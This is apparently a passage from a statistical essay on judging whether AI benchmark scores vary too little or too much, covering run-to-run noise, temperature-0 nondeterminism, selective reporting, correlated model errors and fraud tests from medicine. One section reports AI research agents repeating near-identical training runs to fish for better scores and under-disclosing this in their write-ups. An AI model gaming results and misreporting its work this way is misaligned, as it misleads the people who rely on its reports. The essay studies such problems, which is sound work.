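Rearranging the variance formula shows what the bound contains. For right-or-wrong items,

p(1 − p) = V + mean of p_i(1 − p_i).

This equation applies the law of total variance, and Wang credits *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with applying that law to language model evaluations. Wang calls the left side the total variance, V the data variance, and the last term the prediction variance. The bound therefore includes both data and prediction noise, although only prediction noise makes runs on the same items differ.

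Wang also compares the two with a simple model in which item success probabilities follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the mean score. At a mean of 50%, many items have probabilities near 0 or 1 and fewer fall in between. The distribution's variance is p(1 − p)/2, so data noise and prediction noise each make up half of the total variance. The scores of repeated runs should then have half the variance given by the bound, or 71% of its standard deviation.

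The model fits the twelve SWE-bench configurations closely. It predicts a total test statistic of 54, and the actual total is 53.0. It also predicts that, with ten runs, the low-variance test would flag about a third of honest results, or four of the twelve configurations, and the test did flag four.

Half is only a rough guide, because the split depends on both the model and the benchmark. Wang finds that stronger models tend to have a larger share of items that they almost always solve or almost always fail, which lowers the scatter relative to the bound. By contrast, a model that can only guess on a four-option multiple-choice test has a 25% chance on every item, so V is zero and the variance equals the bound.

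### How far other benchmarks fall below the bound

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of noise for 16 models on programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each model attempted 99 recent problems five times with each of two prompts, and the site's own judge marked the solutions. With the more detailed prompt, 79.7% of problems on average had the same result in all five runs.

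A reader might calculate a confidence interval by treating all 495 results from one model as independent. For the median model, this interval is 1.96 times too wide for performance on these 99 problems, but only about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems of the same kind.

The error is easy to make. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends confidence intervals based on the pooled formula, even though it also separates the noise between questions from the noise between runs of the same question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives an extreme case. If a model gives identical answers every time, more runs add no information, but a test that treats them as independent can produce an arbitrarily small p-value.

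If a ± figure in a benchmark table is exactly √[p(1 − p)/(NR)], the evaluator probably calculated it from the mean score instead of measuring the scatter between runs. In that case, a low-variance test on the figure would give no information about the runs.

Mustahsan and colleagues summarise the noise with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between items. The rest is prediction noise, so the expected standard deviation of run scores is the bound times the square root of one minus the intraclass correlation. If the correlation is 0.75, the expected standard deviation is half the bound.

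They measured the correlation on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions require an AI agent to reason and use tools such as web search, and FRAMES questions require combining information from several documents. Most models answered each question 64 times, and a language model graded the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES.

A version of GPT-4o with web search had the lowest figure, on GAIA's hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of questions correctly. GPT-5 with search had the highest, on the easiest level.

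*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the model was less predictable. The benchmark tests coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, for a total of 32 items. The researchers ran GLM-5.1 five times on these items and checked its work with automated tests. It passed 15 items in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. Of those 16, it passed three items in one run, five in two runs, four in three runs and four in four runs.

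With these counts, the pass@2 formula gives an expected standard deviation of 6.3 points. This is 80% of the 7.9-point bound, even though half of the items varied.

The next table shows how these differences would affect the low-variance test. The last column is the chance that the test would flag five genuine runs at the 5% level, using the chi-square formula. These rates are approximate, especially for the hardest level of GAIA, which has only 26 questions.

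| Benchmark and model | Expected standard deviation as a share of the bound | Chance of a false alarm with five runs |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, Qwen-Turbo | 22% | 99% |
| GAIA, easiest level, GPT-5 with search | 48% | 47% |
| LeetCode, median of 14 models | 51% | 40% |
| LeetCode, Gemini 3 Flash | 65% | 21% |
| AgentLens, GLM-5.1 | 80% | 11% |
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-4o with search | 83% | 9% |

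Every rate is above the test's nominal 5%. The differences between models on the same benchmark matter as much as the rates, because they mean that no single correction to the bound could work for every model. On the LeetCode problems, a standard deviation of 1.1 points would be normal for Qwen-Turbo but less than half the 2.5 expected for Gemini 3 Flash.

Zhou and colleagues note that Qwen-Turbo would also show almost no scatter if its provider stored an answer and returned it each time, and their data can't rule this out. They also ran their models at a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and they expect more scatter at higher settings.

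The AgentLens leaderboard ranks models by a quality index, which averages the automated test results with five ratings from a language model. The right-or-wrong formula applies to a share of items solved, so it doesn't fit this index. Averaging six measures removes much of the variation, and several of them give partial credit. Over the five runs, GLM-5.1's index had a mean of 67.3 and a standard deviation of 0.94. If a reader applied the formula anyway, with 32 items, it would predict a standard deviation of 8.3, and the low-variance test would give a p-value of about 3 in 10,000.

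### When the bound applies again

If each run draws fresh items at random from a very large pool, the run scores also include data noise, and the bound is the right null model again. A benchmark might do this by generating new arithmetic problems for every run.

If the pool is limited, the answer lies between the two formulas. Suppose each run draws N different items from a pool of M. The variance of a run score is then

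[mean of p_i(1 − p_i) + V × (M − N)/(M − 1)] / N,

where the mean and V now refer to the whole pool. If every run uses the entire pool, M equals N, the term with V disappears and the result is the formula for fixed items. As the pool grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the variance approaches the bound.

A random sample of questions is still a fixed test set if every run uses the same sample. Mustahsan and colleagues drew 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions at random and used those 50 in every run. For the steadiest model they tested on FRAMES, the expected standard deviation was about 54% of the bound. If they had drawn a new set of 50 for each run, the fraction in the formula would have been 774/823, or 0.94, and the expected standard deviation would have been about 98% of the bound.

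## Seeds, temperature, shared graders and selected runs

The bound and the fixed-item formula both assume that runs are independent, meaning that chance variation in one run is unrelated to chance variation in another. Real evaluations can break this assumption. Scores will be closer together than the formulas predict if runs share their random choices, and further apart if something such as a server outage affects many items in one run but not in the next. Evaluators also change the spread of the scores when they report only some of their runs.

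### Runs that repeat one another

Three identical scores can arise without fabrication. If an evaluator reuses one seed and the software is deterministic, every run will contain the same answers, whatever the temperature. Some evaluation tools save each response and return it when the same request is repeated, so a second run adds no new data. (Prompt caching doesn't have this effect, because it saves only the processing of the input and the model still generates a new answer.) Someone may also enter one run twice by mistake. Any of these can make the standard deviation zero even though the score came from a real run.

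The spread between repeated runs also depends on which steps are repeated. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between runs was 0.0107. When they retrained programs that agents had already delivered from scratch, the scores moved by only about 0.0002. An evaluator who repeated only the retraining could therefore honestly report a spread about fifty times smaller.

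Seed numbers in a table don't show that the code used them. In the main experiments by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the seed was a label that no code read.

To judge a tie, a reader can calculate how often independent runs would match by chance. Let s be the run-to-run standard deviation measured in items, so that one percentage point on a 500-item benchmark is 5 items. If the number of solved items roughly follows a normal distribution, the chance that three runs solve the same number is

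1 / (2π√3 s²) ≈ 0.09 / s².

This comes from cubing the probability of each possible total and adding the cubes. It is reasonably accurate when s is at least one item.

Devstral-2 on nano-agent had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over 500 tasks, or 5.5 tasks, so three of its runs would all tie about 0.3% of the time. Using the bound instead of the measured standard deviation would give 0.08%, which is nearly four times too low. For Qwen-Turbo on the 99 LeetCode problems, the standard deviation is about 1.1 problems and the chance of a tie is about 8%. In a table of a dozen such models, at least one would probably have three tied runs.

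Results for each task make a tied total easier to interpret. In the two runs of Qwen3.7 Max that LayerLens described, the agent solved 53 of the 500 tasks in only one of the two runs. Two independent runs that vary this much might tie on the total, but the chance that they agree on every task is less than 1 in 10²². If all 500 results match, the likely explanations are a copied run, stored responses or deterministic software.

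A copied run is harder to spot when it is reported with more genuine ones. If one of R reported scores duplicates another, the expected variance falls by a fraction 2/[R(R − 1)]. This removes all the variance with two runs but only a tenth of it with five, which is far too little for the low-variance test to detect.

### Why temperature 0 rarely gives identical runs

Repeated runs at temperature 0 usually differ even though they involve no random draw, because the calculated probabilities shift slightly from one request to the next.

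Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 on a computer, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one has the higher probability, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

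*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of additions changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its chips split up long sums differently depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. He argues that the operations in ordinary text generation give identical results when the whole batch is the same, so the changes do not come from the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a chip finish their work, which is a popular alternative explanation.

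He gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which the software adds up the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but inference was slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. An evaluator who used such software at temperature 0 would get zero scatter, and the low-variance test would flag the result every time.

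Temperature 0 guarantees identical answers only if the rest of the set-up stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, the number of chips and the chip version can all change a model's answers at that setting. The problem is worst for models that reason at length, because a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites standard deviations of up to nine percentage points at temperature 0.

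Answers with different wording can still get the same score. A grader checking that Feynman was born in New York would mark all 1,000 answers correct. So runs of a benchmark with short factual answers can tie even if the responses vary.

Coding agents have more chances to diverge because they take many steps and their tools may also behave unpredictably. In the SWE-bench study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the six configurations at temperature 0 had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. Four varied more than the same model and scaffold did at its usual temperature, and none varied less. The average variance was 46% higher at temperature 0, although a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. The researchers ran two of the models on their own servers and used the third through its developer's hosted service, and results varied for all three.

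Temperature 0 also changed what the benchmark measured. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent scored 11 points lower than at its usual temperature, with just as much scatter.

### Disturbances that affect a whole run

Anything that raises or lowers the score of an entire run adds to the scatter, and having more items doesn't average it away. If these shifts have a standard deviation of τ, the variance of run scores is roughly

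[mean of p_i(1 − p_i)] / N + τ².

Suppose a model averages 70% on 500 items, with a natural standard deviation of 1 point between runs. If an outage causes 5% of the items to fail in one of five runs, that run loses about 3.5 points, and the expected standard deviation across the five runs rises from 1 point to about 1.9. This is close to the bound of 2.05, so the results would appear to fit the wrong null model well.

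A provider can cause similar shifts by changing the model behind a name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names, but they couldn't control which build the provider served. Their measured variation therefore includes any build changes during the period when they collected runs.

If the same strict grader marks every run, all the scores are lower, but the distance between them hardly changes. Messing estimated that when three language models judged 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. Differences in how judges treated particular responses added 16.7%, while repeating the same request to the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%. An evaluator who used one judge throughout could therefore report very steady scores that would change considerably under another judge. If the judge changed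 between runs, the disagreement between judges would appear as scatter in the scores.

LiveMCPBench, the tool-use benchmark whose scatter exceeded the bound, has an unusually variable grader. For each of its 95 tasks, a language model writes a list of key points that a good answer should cover, and a language model then judges the agent's work against that list. Each run repeats both steps, including writing the list, so the same work can be judged by different criteria. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* reports 23 runs, with a mean of 69.4% and between 55 and 73 tasks solved per run.

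The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is above the bound of 4.7, but this isn't clear evidence that something moved many items together. Even if the true standard deviation were 4.7 points, 23 runs would show 5.4 or more about 15% of the time. New criteria for each task also make individual results less predictable without linking one task to another. Noise that is independent across tasks can raise the expected variance only up to the bound.

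The result is harder to explain if the tasks differed in difficulty as much as they do in Wang's simple model. The expected standard deviation would then be 3.3 points, and the chance of seeing 5.4 or more would be below 1 in 10,000. Shifts affecting whole runs, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, would make up the difference. Alternatively, the grader may have been so erratic that the tasks had nearly equal chances of a pass. Grading the same saved transcripts repeatedly would separate the grader's noise from the agent's, but the audit did not do this.

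### Reporting only some of the runs

How much selective reporting reduces the scatter depends on which runs the evaluator drops. The table shows the effect of some simple selection rules on independent runs with normally distributed scores. "Natural" means the standard deviation across all runs, and the last column is the square root of the average variance among the reported scores.

| Runs reported | Change in the mean | Reported standard deviation |
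|---|---|---|
| All | None | 100% of natural |
| Best three of five | +0.55 natural standard deviations | 70% of natural |
| Middle three of five | None | 60% of natural |
| Best three of ten | +1.07 natural standard deviations | 55% of natural |

Choosing the best three of ten runs roughly halves the scatter and raises the mean by about one standard deviation. Dropping the highest and lowest of five runs has nearly the same effect on scatter without favouring the model. A reader can't tell from a low standard deviation whether the best runs were chosen, the extremes were dropped, or the model was steady.

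Selecting runs is sometimes reasonable. The evaluation in *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can innovate, used the best of three runs, counted only runs with a valid submission, and stated both rules. Keeping the best attempt also makes sense for someone who needs one good program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that choosing the best of three valid attempts typically improved the score on hidden data by 0.0081, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But the best of three equally good runs scores, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a best-of-three score isn't comparable with the average of single runs.

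Evaluators may also have good reason to exclude runs. Ten of the 312 runs in the same experiment broke the task's rules on data, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding them lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. This was the right decision, and it also made the remaining runs look more alike.

Selection can also happen within a run. Harness Lab, the software that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* introduced, can retry items that failed because of a temporary fault and merge the new results into the old run. If an evaluator retried every failed item once, whatever the cause, the score would measure pass@2 instead of pass@1. For Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified, the reported score would be 77% instead of 71.7%.

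AI agents that do research have also picked favourable runs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI that gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a language model. When the agents struggled, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make some results look better.

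Their working transcripts show that both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, and that little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the effect of selection.

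The low-variance test could not have detected this selection, because a single best result has no scatter. The expected gain from choosing the best run also grows with the number of runs. The best of ten equally good runs averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a useless method can appear to work if its baseline ran only once. Choosing the best run separately for each dataset adds another chance of a false improvement with each dataset.

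### What the ± figure might mean

Suppose a paper reports 70% with a ± figure for a benchmark of 100 right-or-wrong items. The five run scores were 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74%. The model solved 50 items in every run, 20 in three runs, 20 in two runs and 10 in none. The next table gives nine figures an evaluator could calculate from these results. The last column shows the p-value a reader would get from the low-variance test by mistaking the figure for the usual standard deviation across runs and comparing it with the bound of 4.6 points.

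| Meaning of ± | Calculation | Points | p-value if misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across runs, dividing by R − 1 | √(40/4) | 3.2 | 0.25 (correct reading) |
| Standard deviation across runs, dividing by R | √(40/5) | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| Standard error over runs | 3.16/√5 | 1.4 | 0.016 |
| Bootstrap standard error over runs | 2.83/√5 | 1.3 | 0.010 |
| 95% confidence half-width over runs, normal | 1.96 × 1.41 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
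| 95% confidence half-width over runs, allowing for only five | 2.78 × 1.41 | 3.9 | 0.43 |
| Standard error treating all 500 marks as independent | √(0.21/500) | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Standard error over items | 33.8/√100 | 3.4 | 0.30 |
| 95% confidence half-width over items | 1.96 × 3.38 | 6.6 | 0.92 |

The 40 is the sum of squared differences from the mean, and 33.8 points is the standard deviation of the 100 items' solve rates. A bootstrap estimates error by recalculating the mean from many random resamples of the data, in this case the five runs. Resampling the items instead would give an estimated error of about 3.4 points.

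The largest figure is five times the smallest, although all nine describe the same 500 marks. Two of the nine would make the low-variance test reject at the 5% level only because the reader misunderstood the label. Misreading the label can also hide a problem. If someone invented five nearly identical run scores but reported a standard error over items, the ± figure would look normal.

Training seeds are another source of confusion. Researchers sometimes train several copies of a model from different random starting points, test each copy once, and report the scatter among their scores. The figures in the table don't measure that scatter, because all five runs came from one trained model. The agents in InnovationEval exploited scatter between training runs.

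Even a correctly labelled error bar usually covers only some of the uncertainty. Messing found that conventional standard errors for a safety benchmark and a test of political ideology were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also accounted for choices such as the judge and prompt wording. An interval can therefore be too narrow for drawing conclusions about a model even when the evaluator has honestly reported what they calculated.

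### What a paper must state

Bjarnason and colleagues label their ± figures as standard deviations over ten runs with identical settings, and this is why a reader can compare them with a null model at all. For most papers, a reader would need the following before testing the scatter:

- The number of items and runs, how the score combines the items, and whether every run used the same items.
- What the ± figure is, including the divisor or confidence level, and what varied: the model's answers, its training, the items or the grader.
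- The temperature, whether the seeds actually controlled the sampling, and whether the software was deterministic.
- Whether each run generated new answers, or reused stored responses or old outputs.
- The grader and its version, and whether the grader, its criteria or the model's provider changed between runs.
- How many runs the evaluator started, which ones the paper leaves out and why, and which items the evaluator retried.

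With item results from every published run, a reader could find duplicate runs and recalculate the ± figure. The number of runs started would still have to come from the evaluator or the logs, because some runs may never have been published.

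## Scores of different models that are too close together

The models in a results table may have oddly similar scores. The test for this takes one result from each of several conditions, such as treatments or models, and checks whether the results differ by less than independent samples would. Simonsohn's simulation of Smeesters's twelve groups was a test of this kind. The calculation is the same as in the low-variance test, except that the standard deviation is across conditions instead of runs.

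As in Simonsohn's simulation, the null model gives every condition the same true average. It also assumes that the samples are independent. Medical trials usually meet this assumption because each group contains different patients, but the AI models in a benchmark table all answer the same items.

### Fujii's well-matched patients

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments at random. Its baseline table compares the groups before treatment, on variables such as age and weight. Suppose there are two groups of 50 patients, and ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The groups' average ages will typically differ by about 10 × √(2/50), or 2 years, and by 0.1 years or less only about 4% of the time. One match that close means little, but a table full of them would be very unlikely.

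Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published many trials of drugs that prevent nausea after surgery. In 2000, Kranke, Apfel and colleagues called his results "incredibly nice" in *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting*. In 2012, John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in England, analysed 168 of Fujii's trials. He found that many of the patterns had an "infinitesimally small" likelihood of arising by chance, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*. Fujii's university fired him that year. Journals retracted 183 of his papers according to that article, or 172 according to a more recent count.

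Fujii's trials also agreed with one another unusually well. Carlisle (2012), in *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, measured this with I², the share of the variation between trials that chance can't explain. I² was zero in 15 of 19 combinations of drug and outcome for Fujii's trials, but in only one of 19 for other authors' trials. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the baseline tables, because I² would be zero more than half the time if every trial measured exactly the same effect, and one research group following one protocol might get more consistent results than many groups would.

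*Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) describes the refined version of Carlisle's method. For each row of the baseline table, the analyst calculates the probability that random allocation would produce groups at least as similar as those reported. The analyst then converts each probability to a z-score (its position on a standard normal curve), adds the z-scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of rows to get one combined probability for the trial.

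Dividing by the square root assumes that the rows are independent, but they can be correlated. For example, heavier patients tend to be taller. If ten independent rows each have a probability of 0.2, the combined probability is 0.004. If the ten z-scores instead have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, the combined probability is 0.11.

Klang and Olsson applied the method to 568 trials from many fields of medicine. The groups were too similar at the 5% level in 45 trials (7.9%). Assuming a correlation of 0.4 between all baseline variables reduced the share to 3.3%, below the 5% expected by chance. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could explain nine of the 45 trials first flagged.

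### Why too much similarity is hard to detect

Statisticians call results that vary too little under-dispersed, and results that vary too much over-dispersed. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* (Barnett, 2023) describes a program that extracts baseline tables from published papers and checks for both. For each row, the program divides the difference between two groups by the standard error of that difference to get a t-statistic. It then estimates the probability that the t-statistics are more or less spread out than random allocation would make them, and flags the trial if that probability exceeds 95%.

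Barnett tested the method on simulated trials. To make groups too similar, he copied half of the averages and percentages from one group to the other. The method flagged only 16% of these trials, compared with 84% of the trials in which he made the groups too different by adding a large number to some results.

The gap exists because a difference can be arbitrarily large but can't be smaller than zero. In a table with 12 rows, the squared t-statistics should add up to about 12. A row with a t-statistic of 6 adds 36 to the total, which is enough to expose the table, while a row with identical groups lowers the total by only about 1. An analyst therefore needs many suspiciously similar rows, and Barnett recommends combining tables from several trials by the same author. Carlisle could do this with Fujii, who had published many trials.

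An older test, which checks whether the p-values in a table are evenly spread, caught 95% of the trials with copied results, but it also flagged 44% of honest trials with skewed data, such as lengths of hospital stay. Benchmark scores are usually percentages of items solved, and *Testing baseline tables in trials for signs of fraud* (Barnett, 2025) adds that percentages can cause false alarms too, because a common test for comparing them gives p-values that are not evenly spread even when the allocation was random.

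Among 2,245 published trials, Barnett's method flagged 3.6% as under-dispersed. Some of the flagged trials had innocent explanations. One was actually a study that had matched its groups by age and sex instead of randomising them. Another had labelled proportions as percentages, so both groups seemed to have values near zero on many rows.

### Models that fail the same items

Models on a benchmark are matched far more closely than the groups in that study, because every model gets the same items. If the items happen to be easy, all the scores rise together.

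Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question on a legal benchmark chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

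These agreement rates describe which wrong answer the models choose, but the spread of scores depends on whether they fail the same items. Wang plotted results for individual items on SWE-bench Verified and on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, and found that models with similar overall scores also did similarly on each item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* predicts some correlation even between unrelated models.

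Let A and B be two models' marks on the same randomly chosen item. The variance of the difference between them is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

If A and B are two models' results on the same item, the variance of their difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). Dividing this by the number of items, N, gives the variance of the difference between the models' run scores. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the models tend to solve and fail the same items. If the models are equally good and their results are independent, the covariance is zero and the per-item variance of the difference is 2Var(A).

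Wang measured this variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that it was typically close to Var(A), half the value for independent results. At that variance, two models that each score 50% would differ on about a quarter of the items, rather than the half expected if their results were independent.

The Beta model from the discussion of repeated runs predicts this halving. If two models have the same success probability on each item, their covariance equals the data variance V, which is p(1 − p)/2 in the Beta model. Subtracting twice this covariance from 2p(1 − p) leaves p(1 − p), which is Var(A).

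The variance can be smaller still for variants of one model, because nearly the same items are hard for them. Wang compared two versions of a coding model that were trained differently from the same checkpoint. The standard error from the choice of items was about one-sixth of that from varying answers, so averaging several answers to each item would remove most of the noise in the difference between their scores. But when models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice benchmark, Wang finds that the noise is closer to what we would expect if their scores were independent.

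The next table gives Wang's figures for two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models' scores on each problem, and averaging uses enough runs of each model to remove most of the prediction noise.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for significance at 5% (points) |
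|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

The smaller error in the last row helps someone looking for real improvements. But an analyst who uses the first row to check for fabrication will expect honest scores to differ three to six times as much as they actually do.

### Eight variants of one model

Suppose a paper reports HumanEval scores for eight fine-tuned variants of one model, all close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the variants. If the scores came from independent samples of 164 problems, the expected standard deviation would be √(0.25/164), or 3.9 points. The test statistic is 7 × 1.5²/3.9², or about 1.03. With seven degrees of freedom, the probability of a value this low is about 0.006.

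Now suppose that all eight variants always solve the same 70 problems, always fail another 70, and have an even chance of solving each of the remaining 24. Each variant's expected score is still 82 out of 164, or 50%. Only the 24 uncertain problems can make the scores differ, so the standard deviation is √(24 × 0.25), or 2.45 problems (1.5 percentage points). The reported scatter matches that, and the test would flag about 96% of honest tables like this one.

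For other sets of equally good models, the expected standard deviation of the scores is √[Var(A − B)/(2N)], where Var(A − B) is the paired variance, because the variance of a set of scores equals half the average squared difference between pairs. The table evaluates the same 1.5 points under three null models.

| Null model | Expected standard deviation (points) | Probability of 1.5 points or less |
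|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 3.9 | 0.006 |
| Wang's typical paired variance | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| Variants that share 140 settled problems | 1.5 | 0.58 |

The test would flag even eight models from different companies about 26% of the time at the 5% level if they were equally good and had Wang's typical paired variance. If each score were an average over many runs, Wang's error of 1 to 2 points for a difference would correspond to a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.4 points across models, so a spread of 1.5 points would be slightly larger than expected.

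An LLM grader can also bring different models' scores closer together. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when evaluators treat one model's answers as the correct ones. The grader raised weaker models' scores by accepting wrong answers that matched its own, and lowered stronger models' scores by rejecting correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

### When closeness would be informative

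If an evaluator drew a separate random sample of items for each model from a large pool, the covariance would disappear and the test would work as it does for groups of patients. Few evaluators would want this, because it would make real differences between models harder to detect.

The practical alternative is to publish every model's result on every item. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to compare any number of models by separating the effect of each question from the effect of each model. The method is meant to find real differences, but the variation left after removing both effects also shows how far apart the scores of equally good models should be.

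For right-or-wrong items, this spread can be calculated with the earlier formula for repeated runs, using K models in place of R runs. An item that c models solve adds c(K − c)/[K(K − 1)] to the expected variance of the number of items solved. In the invented example, these contributions should add up to about 6, and the square root gives the expected spread of 2.45 problems.

Scores much closer together than this calculation predicts could be evidence of fabrication. If the variants had an even chance on 60 problems instead of 24, the variance would be about 15 and the expected standard deviation 3.9 problems. The probability that the eight scores would have a standard deviation of one problem or less would then be about 0.0004. Such a result would need an explanation, although the author might have chosen eight variants with similar scores. The calculation also assumes that chance determines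 which variants solve a contested problem. Variants with different but stable strengths could produce the same close scores every time.

Results on individual questions can also show that two models are nearly the same. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Models this alike would get almost equal scores on any similar benchmark, even if every run was honest.

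## The last-digit test on benchmark scores

The other classic test uses only the rightmost digit of each score, regardless of how close the scores are to one another. The analyst counts how many of n numbers end in each digit and compares the counts with n/10, using the same chi-square statistic (X²) that Fisher applied to Mendel's peas. If the numbers are independent and all ten final digits are equally likely, X² has nine degrees of freedom and exceeds 16.9 in only about 5% of honest data sets.

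### Why invented digits stand out

The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which deals with misconduct in federally funded health research, has used the test in its investigations. ORI's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution* explains the reasoning with counts of radioactivity. If a laboratory counts one sample three times and gets 5179, 5118 and 5134, only the first two digits repeat. The counter records more digits than the procedure can reproduce, so the last ones are effectively random. Someone who invents a count must choose the leading digits carefully to make it believable, but is likely to give the last digits little thought.

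ORI describes two cases. In the first, a researcher's notebook mixed real and invented counts. Investigators could identify the invented ones because the radioactive spots had to be cut out of the experimental sheets before a machine could count them, and these spots had not been cut out. The last digits of the invented counts differed significantly from uniform, while those of the real counts, which were supported by counter tapes, did not. In the second case, the notebooks supported every column of a published table except one, and only that column had uneven last digits. The journal retracted the paper. In both cases, investigators had physical or written evidence besides the digits, and genuine numbers from the same source for comparison.

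People find it hard to produce uniform digits even when they try. Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, asked volunteers to make up random three-digit lottery numbers. Among the 8,280 digits they chose, the order from most to least common was 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8, 5. The volunteers did best with the leftmost digit, but those who succeeded in one position did not tend to succeed in another. Their choices also had little in common, so there is no single digit that all fabricators favor.

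Honest people can produce far more uneven digits than these. De Lusignan, Belsey and colleagues examined 85,000 readings from English general practices in *End-digit preference in blood pressure recordings of patients with ischaemic heart disease*, and found that 64% of the systolic values ended in zero because doctors and nurses had rounded them. Zero was among the digits that Mosimann's volunteers liked least, so checking which digits are overrepresented can help to distinguish rounding from invention, which X² alone can't do.

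### The dispute over digits in Nature

In 2004, two researchers reported that the last digits of statistics published in *Nature* were not uniformly distributed, and suggested that careless rounding was the cause. Newspapers covered the finding, and it contributed to new statistical guidelines for the *Nature* journals.

Jeng (2006) pointed out in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* that the researchers had used the wrong test. They had applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares data with a continuous distribution. In their software, this meant comparing the last digits with a distribution that allows any number between 0 and 9, including 2.68. For 610 test statistics, this gave a p-value below 0.0005, while the chi-square test gives X² = 6.5 and a p-value of 0.69. For another 181 numbers, which were themselves p-values, the correction changed the test's p-value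 from 0.043 to 0.086. Jeng concluded that there was no significant evidence of errors in the digits.

Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)³*, thought this conclusion put too much weight on the 5% threshold, since 0.043 and 0.086 mean much the same. They collected 190 more p-values from the next three volumes of *Nature* and used the chi-square test that Jeng recommended. The last digits of the combined 371 values were clearly not uniform (p < 0.001). Only 24 ended in 0, compared with about 37 expected, and 152 ended in 1, 2 or 3, compared with about 111 expected.

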